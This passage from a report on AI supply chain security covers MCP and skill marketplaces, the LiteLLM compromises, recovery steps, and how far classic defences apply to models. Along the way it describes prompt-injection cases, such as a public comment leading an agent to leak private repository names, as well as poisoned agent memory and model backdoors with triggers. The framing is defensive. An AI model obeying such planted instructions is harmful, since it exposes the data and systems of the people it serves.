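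The developers of some code editors have made a similar mistake without any model being involved. Cursor, Windsurf and other editors based on Microsoft's VS Code inherited its list of recommended extensions, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*. Some of those extensions did not exist on Open VSX, where these editors get their extensions, so anyone could have claimed the names. Koi tested this with a harmless placeholder for a database extension, which drew more than 500 installs, Aviatrix reports. This directly tested whether people install what an editor recommends, but it didn't measure how many saw the recommendation and ignored it.

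### The dispute over commands in the MCP developer kit

In April 2026 the security vendor OX Security published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, which describes what the company considers a critical flaw in Anthropic's developer kit for MCP. To start a local server, the kit runs a command from the application's settings without checking what the command does.

This is harmless when developers write their own settings, because they could run the same command themselves. But if a web product lets customers add MCP servers through a form and passes their entries to the kit unchecked, a customer can run any command on the product's machine and perhaps read other customers' data.

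OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* gives Anthropic's response as OX understood it. Anthropic confirmed that the kit behaves as designed, called the design a secure default and held developers responsible for checking what they pass to it. OX had proposed four changes, which flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists:

- start servers only from a declared manifest, not from any command
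- block high-risk programs by default
- require developers to switch on a "dangerous mode" before using changeable settings
- have marketplaces demand manifests signed by verified developers

Anthropic declined all four, according to flyingpenguin, a blog that sides strongly with OX.

OX's largest numbers are the least informative. The 150 million figure counts downloads, mostly of software that strangers can't reach, and "up to 200,000" servers is an upper limit. OX reports about 7,000 exposed servers, and its best evidence is that it ran commands on six production platforms. It also traced at least ten serious flaws in other companies' products to the same cause. Since so many teams made the same mistake, a safer default would probably have prevented some of these flaws. Anthropic's position also has merit, because local servers commonly start through general-purpose programs such as Node.js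 or Python. These programs can run almost anything, so blocking a few risky commands in the kit would leave large gaps.

LiteLLM, the retailer's gateway, was one of the affected products, and it fixed its own code without waiting for the kit to change. LiteLLM says it corrected the flaw, CVE-2026-30623, in test version 1.83.6-nightly and stable version 1.83.7. Anyone with a valid LiteLLM key could previously reach the functions that start a server, which are now restricted to administrators. LiteLLM stresses that strangers without a key could not use the flaw, but any key the gateway had issued to an application or employee would have been enough.

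### What marketplaces check

A public listing is weak evidence that anyone has examined a tool. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that OX Security looked at 15,465 MCP servers in public indexes and found that the marketplaces had not vetted them. Some listings pointed to expired domains. Anyone can register an expired domain and impersonate the old server, and an agent still configured with the old address would connect to the new owner's server.

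Directories can also spread malware. *AgentBaiting* (2026), by the secure-browser vendor Island, describes about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. They appeared over 600 times in public directories such as Glama and LobeHub, and some directories copied the attacker's installation instructions. Island counted more than 14 million downloads, but this figure covers about 200 repositories drawn from the whole operation, which included much besides AI tools.

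Island also tested whether agents would find the fakes without being given a link. Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended a malicious repository when asked for a free Walmart MCP server. When asked for a skill for writing film-style prompts, Claude Code recommended a harmless one but offered a malicious one as an alternative and repeated the malicious skill's instructions. In other runs, it noticed the suspicious files and refused to recommend the repository. These are a few selected examples, so they can't establish a failure rate, but they show that asking an agent to choose a tool does not replace a security review.

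Scanning whole collections gives a rough idea of how common bad tools are. In June 2025, VirusTotal (2025), Google's malware-scanning service, collected 17,845 likely MCP server projects from GitHub and had a language model review the code of each. The model flagged nearly 8%, but many of those were badly written rather than malicious. Koi's *ClawHavoc* first reported 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (about 12%) on ClawHub, the marketplace for the agent OpenClaw, and then 824 among more than 10,700 (under 8%) by 16 February 2026.

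Some marketplaces now show the results of security scans. The skills.sh page for *vercel-deploy* (2026), a skill from the site's own operator, shows an audit by the security vendor Snyk, which gave the skill a "fail" and a critical rating. The skill's purpose is to upload a user's project to Vercel, and Snyk found no backdoor in it. The warning has some merit because the upload can include files with passwords. But if a useful skill from the site's owner fails, users will learn to install skills despite a failed audit. The site had this audit in February, and the cloned Paperclip skills still trended there in July.

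### Which controls would have stopped the four attacks

The table compares five controls against the four attacks. Most entries are judgements based on how each attack worked, because the companies did not test these controls against the attacks.

| Control | Fake MCP servers | Claude Code copy | Cloned skills | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal registry with reviewed, pinned copies | Yes, if someone read the start-up code | Yes, if the copy came from Anthropic | Yes, for a copy of the clean skills | Yes, for the first 15 versions |
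| Re-approval when descriptions or instructions change | No | No | Yes, if it covers every file | No, only the code changed |
| Isolation without credentials | Mostly | Hard, as an editor needs the developer's files | Mostly | No, the emails went through the normal service |
| Narrow permissions | Slightly | Yes, on most machines | Partly | Slightly |
| Human confirmation | No | No | Yes, if the agent asks before each command | Only if it shows every recipient |

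**An internal registry** does the most because it takes the choice of tools away from search results, popularity counts and the model's memory. Island recommends one, and advises rejecting any skill or MCP server that installs through a downloaded executable. The registry has to hold the files themselves. A list of approved names would have let in the tampered Claude Code extension. An entry for the retailer's order lookup might look like this, with invented values:

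```yaml
name: order-lookup
publisher: example-orders
version: 3.2.0
package_sha256: 8e41...c7
tools_sha256: b92f...05
network: api.example-orders.com
permissions: read orders
owner: payments-team
review_by: 2027-03-01
```

A tool needs a review date because it can lose its maintainers without changing. Agentic AI Foundation recommends that companies retire their connectors on a schedule, as the protocol does with its own features, so that outdated ones don't pile up. A registry also prevents the MCPhantom problem, provided the coding agent can install only from it. Telling the agent to prefer the registry would be a weaker safeguard, since one agent ignored npm's warning.

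**Pinned tool definitions** use the fifth line of the entry. When a reviewer approves a server, the gateway computes a hash of every tool's name, description and inputs. It repeats this at each connection and blocks the server if the result differs. If the order lookup's description gained the sentence about home addresses, the hash would change and a person would see the old and new text side by side. The check takes almost no computation, but it creates work for reviewers when suppliers often reword their descriptions. A reviewer who sees a harmless edit every week may stop reading the changes.

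The hash covers only a server's description of its tools, so the hidden recipient in postmark-mcp would not have changed it. For a local server, the retailer also needs to pin the package, as the fourth line does. The retailer cannot pin a hosted server's code, so it should use hosted servers only from suppliers it would trust with the data anyway.

**Isolation** means running a local server in a container or on a separate machine, with access only to the files and addresses it needs. The fake crypto servers would have found no saved passwords there, and a limit on outgoing connections would have stopped them from downloading their payload. Isolation suits the refund agent better than a coding agent, because the refund agent needs little from its machine, while a coding agent is useful because it can reach the developer's projects.

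**Narrow permissions** limit the harm a tool can do with its legitimate access. The German web host Mittwald offered customers a hosted MCP server for managing their accounts, and an attacker used a flaw in it to read customers' session tokens. David (2026) reports in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* that the attacker compromised 56 customer projects, and recommends tokens that work only for particular tasks. Practice seems to lag behind this advice. Okta's *Threat Research* found that the most common ways of authorising agents expose highly privileged secrets, though Okta sells an alternative to them.

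Permissions also need checking in combination. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a demonstrated attack through GitHub's own, legitimate server. Researchers put instructions in a public comment, and when a user asked Claude to look at the project's open issues, the agent published the names of the user's private projects. The attack worked only because the server could read private data, read text from strangers and publish publicly. The retailer's agent already reads strangers' messages, so it should not have both a tool that reads all customer records and one that emails any address.

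Even with these risks, MCP is no worse than giving an agent keys and letting it call services directly. Willison argues that the protocol makes it easier to limit which services an agent can use, keep the keys away from the agent and log what it does. The retailer gets those benefits only if it sets the limits.

**Human confirmation** is the easiest control to add, but also the easiest to overestimate. A prompt can only stop actions that require approval, and the fake servers acted without it. The prompt may also leave out part of what the action will do. Someone approving an email through postmark-mcp would have seen the recipient the agent chose but not the one the package added. The retailer's own payment system, rather than the agent or the tool, should therefore display the amount and the account before a refund goes out. Prompts should also be rare. If the agent pays 2,000 refunds a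 day, staff asked to confirm every one would soon approve everything. If only the 3% above the limit for automatic payment need confirmation, staff have 60 to check and can give each one some thought.

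## Limiting the damage and recovering after a compromise

A harmful component will probably get past all these checks eventually. The damage then depends on what the attacker can reach through it and how quickly the company cuts off that access. The two LiteLLM compromises of 2026 are a good test case for both, although much more is public about the supplier than about its users.

### What happened to LiteLLM's users

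Martin reports that, according to Wiz, the attacker was trying logins stolen through the October release on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, within about four and a half hours of the upload. The attacker wanted to know which AI models each account could use. This fits a pattern called LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI models on someone else's account and leave the owner with the bill. A victim that learned of the problem when PyPI froze the package had less than three hours to replace its AWS keys.

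By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to that release. At least one, Mercor, which recruits specialists to help train AI models, has confirmed a breach linked to the March release. Most of the other evidence about March comes from an archive of stolen files. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that the security firm Hudson Rock found the 153 GB archive, which holds 433,909 files. These include 118,829 data dumps from build machines, which Hudson Rock tied to 2,488 business domains. That is about 48 dumps per domain, which is consistent with the malware running again with each build.

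CloudSEK, another security firm, estimates that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* repeats both numbers. But 434,000 is almost exactly the number of files in the archive, so somebody probably mistook files for pipelines. The number of organisations is better supported because it matches the stolen files. Even so, a company's presence in the archive doesn't mean anyone used its credentials, and some of the files may come from the same group's attack on Trivy.

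Download counts are a worse guide because they can be too high or too low. If the retailer's build system ran 40 builds while the October package was on PyPI and downloaded LiteLLM afresh each time, PyPI would count 40 downloads for one victim. Security firms and company mirrors also add to the count by downloading new releases automatically, often without running them. But if one build put the package into an image that the retailer started on 20 servers, PyPI would count one download for 20 infected machines. It would not count LiteLLM's own infected Docker images at all. Wiz's 49,000 downloads could therefore mean a few hundred victims or many thousands.

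### What an AI gateway holds

The October malware collected the usual credentials, including cloud logins, saved browser passwords and keys for logging in to other machines. Cornelißen adds to this list the model providers' keys in LiteLLM's database, which are specific to gateways. A company that stored all its provider keys there could lose them all at once.

An attacker who compromises a gateway gets more than its keys. Cohen and Shriki point out that the gateway also handles every prompt and response and may connect to the company's tools. LiteLLM can also forward requests to addresses that an administrator chooses, which lets an attacker with administrator access get the cloud credentials of the machine it runs on. LiteLLM doesn't consider this a vulnerability, so it hasn't changed the feature.

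Administrator access to LiteLLM gateways is sometimes easy to get. Of the 3,074 internet-facing gateways that Wiz scanned, 9.6% accepted a default key or required none. *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that all 294 of these gateways accepted the example key, but Wiz's figure includes gateways that required no key. The difference matters little in practice because LiteLLM used to treat every visitor as an administrator when no login was set up. The scan did not cover gateways on private networks, so the rate among all gateways could be higher or lower. *Three's a Crowd* (Wiz, 2026) reports that LiteLLM was present in 36% of the cloud environments in Wiz's data.

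### How far Cathedral's agents got at Anthropic

An attacker can also enter through ordinary business software. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, through flaws in third-party administrative and sales software. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which relies on The Washington Post's reading of Cathedral's report, lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages among the data the agents reached.

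Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it exposed only limited information from its IT, sales and human resources systems. The exposed information included some customers' contact and account details, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Anthropic says the agents did not reach conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

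The two companies disagree mainly about how serious the incident was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty. Cathedral says it followed research standards. Each has an interest in its version, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic has customers to reassure. Anthropic also says that its monitoring detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it blocked the access the same day, and that it has no evidence of anyone else using the flaws. Its wording implies that the monitoring missed the rest of the activity.

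If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its business systems and its models limited the damage. It did not protect the employees whose salaries were exposed. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, called connecting outside applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone. The retailer has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its order system, email service and sales software probably all hold tokens for one another. It should disconnect any of these systems it no longer uses.

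### Nine credentials behind one refund agent

Suppose the retailer installed its gateway in a hurry, and other teams then started using it. An attacker who took over the gateway could reach nine credentials. The third column of the table shows what the attacker could still do after some changes, using limits invented for this example.

| Credential | What a thief could do with it | After the changes |
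|---|---|---|
| Main model provider's key | Run models at the retailer's expense | Used only by this agent, capped at $300 a day |
| Backup provider's key | The same | The same cap |
| Marketing team's provider key | The same | Moved to marketing's own gateway |
| Gateway master key | Create new gateway keys and change settings | Still there |
| Gateway database password | Read stored customer messages | Still there, but messages are deleted after 30 days |
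| Order-system token | Read every customer's orders | Covers one customer and expires in 15 minutes |
| Refund token | Pay a refund on any order | Covers one order and expires in 15 minutes |
| Server's cloud login | Read company files and run cloud models | Reads refund documents only and expires in an hour |
| Code-repository token left over from installation | Change the retailer's software | Deleted |

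Separating keys and clearing out credentials reduces the list from nine credentials to seven. Three of the seven expire within an hour, but a thief could keep using the other four: two capped provider keys, the master key and the database password.

The retailer has to set the cap with the model provider, because LiteLLM's budgets apply to the substitute keys it issues, and a thief with the provider's key can bypass the gateway. If someone steals a key at 18:00 on Friday and the retailer notices at 09:00 on Monday, the thief can spend up to the cap on each of four calendar days, for a total of at most $1,200. Without a cap, a thief who spent $1,000 an hour would cost the retailer $63,000 over the 63 hours. But a thief who uses up the cap also stops the refund agent until the next day. Cloud accounts need separate attention, because their budget alerts often only send a warning. In October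 the attacker was looking for AWS accounts that could run models, so the server's cloud login should have no permission to run any.

Short-lived tokens work because the chat application, not the gateway, requests them. When a customer logs in, the application gets a token for that customer's orders and sends it with the request. An attacker who compromises the gateway then gets only the tokens for current conversations. If 50 customers are chatting, the attacker can read those 50 customers' orders instead of the whole database. But an attacker who stays in the gateway all day gets a new token with each new conversation, so the short lifetime helps mostly after the retailer has disconnected the gateway.

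Outbound network limits can keep stolen credentials from leaving. This gateway needs to contact only two model providers, the order system, the payment system and its own database. The malware in March and October sent its data to domains that contained LiteLLM's name but did not belong to the company. Someone skimming the network log might have mistaken them for genuine, but a rule that allowed only those five destinations would have blocked them. The rule should also block the internal address where cloud servers get their login credentials, if the gateway can work without it. An attacker could still send data out through an allowed service, for example by using another account at the same model provider.

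### Recovering in order

The steps below use the October release as the example. Their order matters because a new key put on a machine that is still infected will soon be stolen.

1. Find every machine that ran the component. The retailer can search its AI-BOMs for version 1.107.0, but those may leave out a build machine that existed for ten minutes, so it also has to search build logs. After the March attack, LiteLLM published scripts from its community for this search. By default they check jobs from 08:00 to 12:44 UTC on the current day, although LiteLLM's own warning covered installations up to 16:00. A team that ran them a day later without changing the dates would have searched the wrong day. The GitHub and GitLab versions also treat a log they can't open as empty, so an expired log looks the same as a clean one. The retailer should list jobs with missing logs as possibly infected.

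2. Isolate those machines. Disconnect them from the network but leave them running if possible, because memory may hold evidence that disappears at shutdown. Copy the disk and logs before anyone cleans up. The retailer should also switch off the refund tool at the payment system and let staff handle refunds for the day.

3. Remove the component. Servers can go straight to step 6, but a developer's laptop may need cleaning first. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* relays LiteLLM's advice to delete the malicious files before reinstalling, because installing a new version over the old one is not enough. The malware ran whenever Python started, and pip, the usual installer, is itself a Python program. It is therefore safer to delete the files with the operating system's own tools. The retailer also has to remove the release from its mirror, caches and stored images, or the next build may bring it back.

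4. Replace every credential the machine could reach. Work from a clean machine and start with credentials that can create others, such as the gateway's master key, then do those that move money, then the rest. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* recommends checking every MCP connection and downstream service too, and reports that attackers looked for the master key in LiteLLM's running process. A search of the files on disk would therefore miss some of what they could take. Revoke each old key and try to use it, since LiteLLM's October attack began with a key that it had meant to revoke. Some credentials need a transition period, as OpenAI's signing certificate did.

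5. Search for later use. Check the records of the model providers, the cloud account and the order and payment systems, from the first possible infection until the old key stopped working. Useful signs are new keys or users, requests for lists of available models, spending in unfamiliar regions and refunds without a matching conversation. IANS Research, in *Anthropic’s AI Models Hacked Three Organizations During Testing* (2026), recommends keeping logs of agents' activity for months in storage that nobody can alter. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that if nobody reviews such logs or gets alerts from them, they may only prove what happened after the damage is done.

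6. Rebuild from a known good version. For October, LiteLLM recommended 1.106.2. The retailer should fetch it by hash and install it on a fresh machine. "Known good" means free of this malware, not free of flaws. LiteLLM's clean release after the March attack, 1.83.0, still had the failed key check that attackers exploited that summer. The gateway's database needs checking as well, because any extra keys the attacker created will still work after the program has been replaced.

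7. Notify the people affected. The retailer may owe notices to customers, business partners, its insurer and the authorities, and it should tell the supplier about anything new it has found. It doesn't have to finish the other steps first, and the legal deadlines often won't allow it.

A small company could hardly do all of this in less than three hours, which is all the time October's victims had if they learned of the attack when PyPI froze the package. The company could isolate the gateway and replace the two provider keys and the cloud login in that time if someone had already written the list.

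### When the harmful component is a model or a memory

If a model's files ran code when they were loaded, the retailer should follow the same seven steps. If the model has a backdoor in its weights, replacing credentials may achieve little, because weights don't usually contain passwords and can't send anything by themselves. There is also no malicious file to delete. Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor, so the retailer has to discard the model, along with every adapted or quantized version made from it, and fine-tune again from a clean base.

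The retailer also has to review the model's decisions. At 2,000 refund requests a day, a model that ran for two weeks made 28,000 decisions. The retailer could run the same requests through the clean replacement and check where the two models disagree. But if each model is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 9.5% of yes-or-no decisions, or 2,660 requests, even without an attack. Staff should therefore look first for phrases or accounts that recur among the disagreements.

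An agent's memory is text that it saves from earlier work and reads again later. If an attacker gets an instruction into it, a fresh copy of the software will load the same instruction. A hash can't distinguish this change from a normal one because memory is supposed to change. The retailer should stop the agent from writing to its memory, keep a copy as evidence, and find the earliest bad entry. It can then restore a copy from before that entry. It should also check summaries, because the agent may have rewritten the instruction in its own words, and a search for the original text won't find it. It should close any open conversations, since they may already contain the instruction.

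Removing compromised entries from an agent's memory is much easier if each entry records when the agent saved it and which message, document or tool it came from. Without those records, the safest choice is to delete the whole memory and rebuild the document index from the original files. A refund agent would lose little because the orders are stored elsewhere, but an agent that has worked on one project for six months would lose a lot.

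A compromised gateway can cause both problems. Because every response passes through the gateway, an attacker could have changed the text after the models produced it, and agents may have saved the altered version to memory. The retailer should treat memories saved during the compromise as suspect, even if the model itself was not tampered with.

### Who has to be told, and how soon

In the EU, the main reporting duties for software makers come from the Cyber Resilience Act. A maker has to report flaws in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect the product's security. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. As adopted in 2024, the Act starts these duties on 11 September 2026 and most of its other requirements on 11 December 2027. The reporting duties also cover products already on the market.

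A hijacked release fits the Act's definition of a severe incident, which includes events that could put malicious code on users' systems. The table's last column shows the deadlines for LiteLLM's October release, counting from about 13:00 UTC on 21 October, when the company learned of it.

| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident | For the October release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours | 24 hours | 22 October, 13:00 |
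| Fuller notification | 72 hours | 72 hours | 24 October, 13:00 |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the fuller notification | 24 November at the latest |

The maker must also inform affected users. These deadlines are short but seem workable, since Wang published LiteLLM's detailed account of the attack about 56 hours after the company learned of it. Whether LiteLLM had to report is less certain. The Act exempts free software published outside any business, but LiteLLM's maker sells an enterprise edition, so the reporting duties probably apply to at least that edition. The Act's fines do not start until December 2027.

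A company that only uses LiteLLM is not its maker, so it doesn't have to file these reports. If the retailer sold a phone app with the refund agent inside, it could count as the maker of that app. Separately, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The definition of a serious incident centres on serious harm to people, property or essential services, so a theft of keys might not qualify.

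The retailer's own main duty probably comes from data protection law. Its gateway stores customers' messages, and the GDPR gives the retailer 72 hours to tell the data protection authority about a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the retailer must tell the customers too. The 72 hours start when the retailer becomes reasonably certain that a breach has happened, so whoever searches the build logs in step 1 should record the time of each finding.

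## How the work differs from conventional software supply chain security

A company recovering from a hijacked package does much the same work whether or not the package belongs to an AI application. It searches logs, isolates machines and replaces keys. A backdoored model or a poisoned agent memory needs different treatment, and specialists disagree about how much of supply chain security has to change for AI applications. This disagreement affects what a company buys and whom it hires. The existing security team can extend its tools to models and agents if the work is mostly the same, but otherwise those tools may make the company feel safer than it is.

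### Two positions on how much carries over

Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) set out Google's position in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* that "we can approach AI models like traditional software". In their comparison, training a model corresponds to building a program. The datasets, training framework and model code are the sources and dependencies, and the trained model is the finished package. An attacker can interfere at similar points in both processes, so similar defences should work. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues draw the two chains side by side in *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, with "Train" in place of "Build". Two people worked on both papers.

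Google had existing tools to extend, such as Binary Authorization for Borg, which keeps a program off its production machines unless several people have approved the code and an approved build system has produced it. This prevents any one person from making an unapproved change. LiteLLM lacked that protection in October, when one owner's token was enough to make such a change.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that reproducible builds, version numbers and signed records "do not transfer to AI systems". The Coalition for Secure AI describes problems that "traditional security measures alone cannot address". *Agent Skill Security* (2026) calls bills of materials, SLSA and Sigstore highly effective for code but "fundamentally blind to the semantic layer". These tools can confirm that a skill's files are intact, but they can't show how a model will interpret the words in them.

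The positions are closer than these quotations suggest. Google's paper accepts that models are opaque, that people can't review huge datasets reliably and that training is harder to record than a build. In *Same same but also different*, Chuvakin (2025) restated Google's view that existing measures "should readily adapt to AI", but also warned against copying risk models over unchanged. The Coalition's word "alone" leaves room for the older measures. The disagreement is partly about scope. Google's paper covers models and data, leaves the quality of a model's behaviour to other papers, and came out seven months before the Model Context Protocol.

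Cesarano and Monperrus draw the sharpest contrast with conventional software, but they overstate it for signatures. A signature detects a change to a model file just as reliably as a change to any other file. They are right that a signature is weaker evidence of how a model was made, because nobody can repeat the training to check.

### Seven controls compared

The last column of the table lists things that are possible with ordinary software, at least in principle, but have no equivalent for models or agents.

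| Control | What carries over | What teams must adapt | What has no equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists of packages and versions | Add models, datasets, prompts and each agent's powers | Scanning a finished model for the datasets behind it |
| Inspection | Reading code, settings and chat templates; scanning for malware | Review skills and tool descriptions as instructions | Reading weights to learn what a model will do |
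| Reproducible builds | Rebuilding packages; repeating a file conversion | Record how the training ran | Retraining to get an identical file |
| Signatures | Signing files and checking the signer | Sign all of a model's files together; add signed records for data | Little for downloaded files; a rented model gives the customer no file to check |
| Patching | Updating packages and model loaders | Retest prompts, adapters and search indexes after a model changes | A small edit that reliably removes a flaw from weights |
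| Isolation | Containers, network limits, short-lived credentials | Limit what an agent can do with its legitimate tools | A firm barrier between instructions and data inside a model |
| Supplier review | Contracts and questions about release pipelines | Ask about training data and notice of model changes | Checking the supplier's answers about training against the product |

The inventory row understates the change for agents. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) points out that a bill of materials describes what software contains, not what an agent is authorized to do. Two refund agents could have identical package lists even though one can only look up orders and the other can pay out money. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes a way to extract the missing facts from an agent program's source code. The resulting list would include which agents can call which tools, what those tools can reach, and which checks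 guard the riskiest actions.

Google doubts that models need a new kind of list. Chaudhuri and colleagues think a provenance record can hold the supply chain facts and a model card can hold the rest. That could work for a model, but neither document would show that an agent can issue refunds.

Signatures have improved the most. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that one participant at an industry summit in September 2024 still considered verifying that a downloaded model came from its claimed author an open problem. The OpenSSF signing format was released nine months later and solves this problem when the maker signs the model and the user checks the signature.

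Developers can isolate the machine an agent runs on, but they can't reliably isolate commands from data in the text it reads. A database can receive a command and a customer's words separately, so it never runs those words as a command, but a model receives both in a single text and can't reliably tell them apart.

### Old and new flaws in 48,682 skills

*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how old and new problems compare. The researchers collected every skill on the ClawHub marketplace in March 2026 and looked for accidental flaws. Outdated packages and mistakes in a skill's own code are familiar from ordinary software. Risky installation instructions that a model reads, and passwords that a skill prints where a model can see them, are specific to agents.

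Vulnerable dependencies, a familiar supply chain problem, were common. Among skills whose dependencies the researchers could identify, 49.6% used a package version with a known flaw. In 78.3% of those cases the flaw was already public when the author published the skill, whereas npm packages mostly become vulnerable after release. But an agent's input could reach the flawed function in only 3.0% of the affected skills. Mistakes in the skills' own code were rarer but far more dangerous. The researchers confirmed them in 315 skills and exploited 21 of the 22 they tried in a sandbox. A team that handled package alerts first would therefore spend most of its time on the less urgent problem.

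The researchers then ran 200 flagged skills with a real agent and planted instructions in outside content that the agent read. The planted command ran with 48.5% of the skills, but it reached a flaw in the skill itself with only 5.0%. In nearly all the other cases, the agent had copied the attacker's text into the command that starts the skill, and the computer's command line ran that text before the skill started, so even a flawless skill would not have prevented the attack. Because a scanner had already flagged these skills, the rate across the whole marketplace could be quite different.

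To fix this, Li and colleagues recommend that the software running an agent stop passing a skill's inputs through the command line. Programmers have long followed the same rule with text from web forms, so a problem specific to agents can still have a conventional fix. This supports Google's side of the argument.

More than half of the skills, 27,102, contained no executable code, so an ordinary code scanner would have nothing to examine in them. The instruction files contained at least 6.6 times as many risky installation instructions as the install scripts, so a scanner that checked only the scripts would miss most of these instructions.

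### Weights that nobody can read

When a supplier changes a package, a reviewer can compare the old and new code line by line. Comparing two versions of an eight-billion-parameter model this way might show billions of changed numbers (weights) without revealing whether the new version would, for example, approve more refunds. Cesarano and Monperrus separate the parts of an AI system by whether people can work out what they do by reading them. This is possible for prompts, scripts and settings files, but not for weights, because training spreads the model's behaviour across all the numbers.

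Google's paper compares a model to bytecode, which is compact code that another program runs. Specialists can take ordinary bytecode apart to work out what it does, but they can only test a model by trying inputs, and only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. If an attacker's trigger phrase appears in one refund request in 100,000, a test on 200 randomly chosen requests would have about a 0.2% chance of including it.

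Hardly anyone reads ordinary packages, and the retailer won't read all of its dependencies. It doesn't have to, because one outsider who reads a package can warn everybody else, as happened within half an hour in the TanStack attack. Outsiders can also test a model's weights and run backdoor scanners on them, but they can't determine what the model does by reading the weights.

### Why retraining gives a different file

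In a reproducible build, anyone who uses the same source code and tools gets exactly the same file. If an outsider's copy has a different hash from the published one, somebody may have tampered with the build.

Unlike a reproducible software build, a repeated training run can produce a different result, partly because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem. Graphics processors do many additions at once, in an order that can vary from run to run, and the small differences build up over millions of training steps. Cesarano and Monperrus add that drivers and other underlying software can also change the result.

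Honestly repeating a model's training would produce a file with a different hash whether or not an attacker had poisoned the original, so the mismatch can't show tampering. Users have to trust whoever recorded the training.

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest dividing the work so that users have to take less on trust. Preparing the data and converting the finished model can give identical results each time, so outsiders can repeat those steps and compare hashes. Only the training then depends on a trusted record. Liu and Tsai's trial with GGUF files suggests this kind of check is realistic for conversion. Researchers have also proposed comparing repeated training runs statistically and using special hardware to certify what ran, but neither method yet works at the scale of the largest models.

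Cost is another obstacle to repeating a training run. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that developers often train in improvised steps across several systems, and may add data or code during a run. Developers might therefore not know exactly what to repeat, even with unlimited money.

### Flaws that have no patch

LangChain's developers fixed their flaw by changing some code, and users replaced one package, but a developer who finds a backdoor in a model's weights has no faulty line of code to change. Training the model again without the bad data is expensive, and training it further may not remove the backdoor. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and GCSCC, a cybersecurity centre at Oxford University, suggests filtering out known triggers before they reach the model. This is a reasonable stopgap, but somebody must first find the trigger, and the backdoor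 may also respond to a slightly different phrase.

Replacing the model can break the parts that depend on it. An adapter needs the exact base model that its developer trained it on. An embedding model turns text into lists of numbers so that software can search by meaning, and a search index works only with the embedding model that produced it. A prompt may depend on answers arriving in a particular format. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that package managers don't check any of these dependencies. If the retailer replaced its embedding model but kept the old index of refund policies, the agent might fetch the wrong policy without any error message. Ordinary software can also fail silently, as FutureSearch's free week showed, but a mismatch between two packages often stops the program.

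Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lock file for the whole combination. The retailer could approximate one by giving each tested set of model, adapter, prompt and index a single release number and logging that number with every response. If complaints rose, staff could trace them to a release and go back to the previous one. With a rented model, they could do this only if the provider still offered the old version.

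### Datasets that leave no trace

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of about five billion captioned images. Developers had used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. But according to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could list all the models derived from the dataset, because no software connected it to them.

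Log4Shell was a severe flaw in the Java package Log4j, which, according to Google's paper, could sit as many as twelve layers down in a program's dependencies. That made repairs slow, but companies could search their machines for the package's files even if they had never kept a list of the packages they used. A dataset leaves no such file in a model. A model may repeat fragments of its training data, which can suggest that it was trained on them, but failing to extract a fragment doesn't prove that it wasn't in the data. If the maker didn't record the dataset during training, a user usually can't find out later which one was used.

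Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to make the record. Developers can add logging to the programs that read data and save models, but another program may read the data without logging it. They can search low-level records of every file access, which miss less but are hard to match to a particular model. They can also run training in a sandbox that blocks access to any file not on a declared list. The sandbox is the most reliable method, but it works only if a company makes every team use it.

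Google left open how detailed the record should be. A dataset's name is easy to store, but its contents can change under the same name. Storing a hash of every example would let a developer check whether a particular one was in the training data. If the retailer trained its refund sorter on 40,000 requests, a list of 32-byte hashes would be about 1.3 MB. If some of those requests later turned out to be fraudulent, the retailer could quickly find every model trained on them. For a dataset the size of LAION-5B, the list would be about 160 GB, which is large but manageable. However, a hash matches only exact copies, so a request with one extra space would be missed.

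Developers of large models also have reasons to keep such records private. Cesarano and Monperrus mention trade secrets, fear of lawsuits and licences that forbid disclosure. They expect that regulation or contracts will have to force some disclosure. The retailer can at least keep full records of its own fine-tuning data, since none of those obstacles should be serious there.

### How attackers got in

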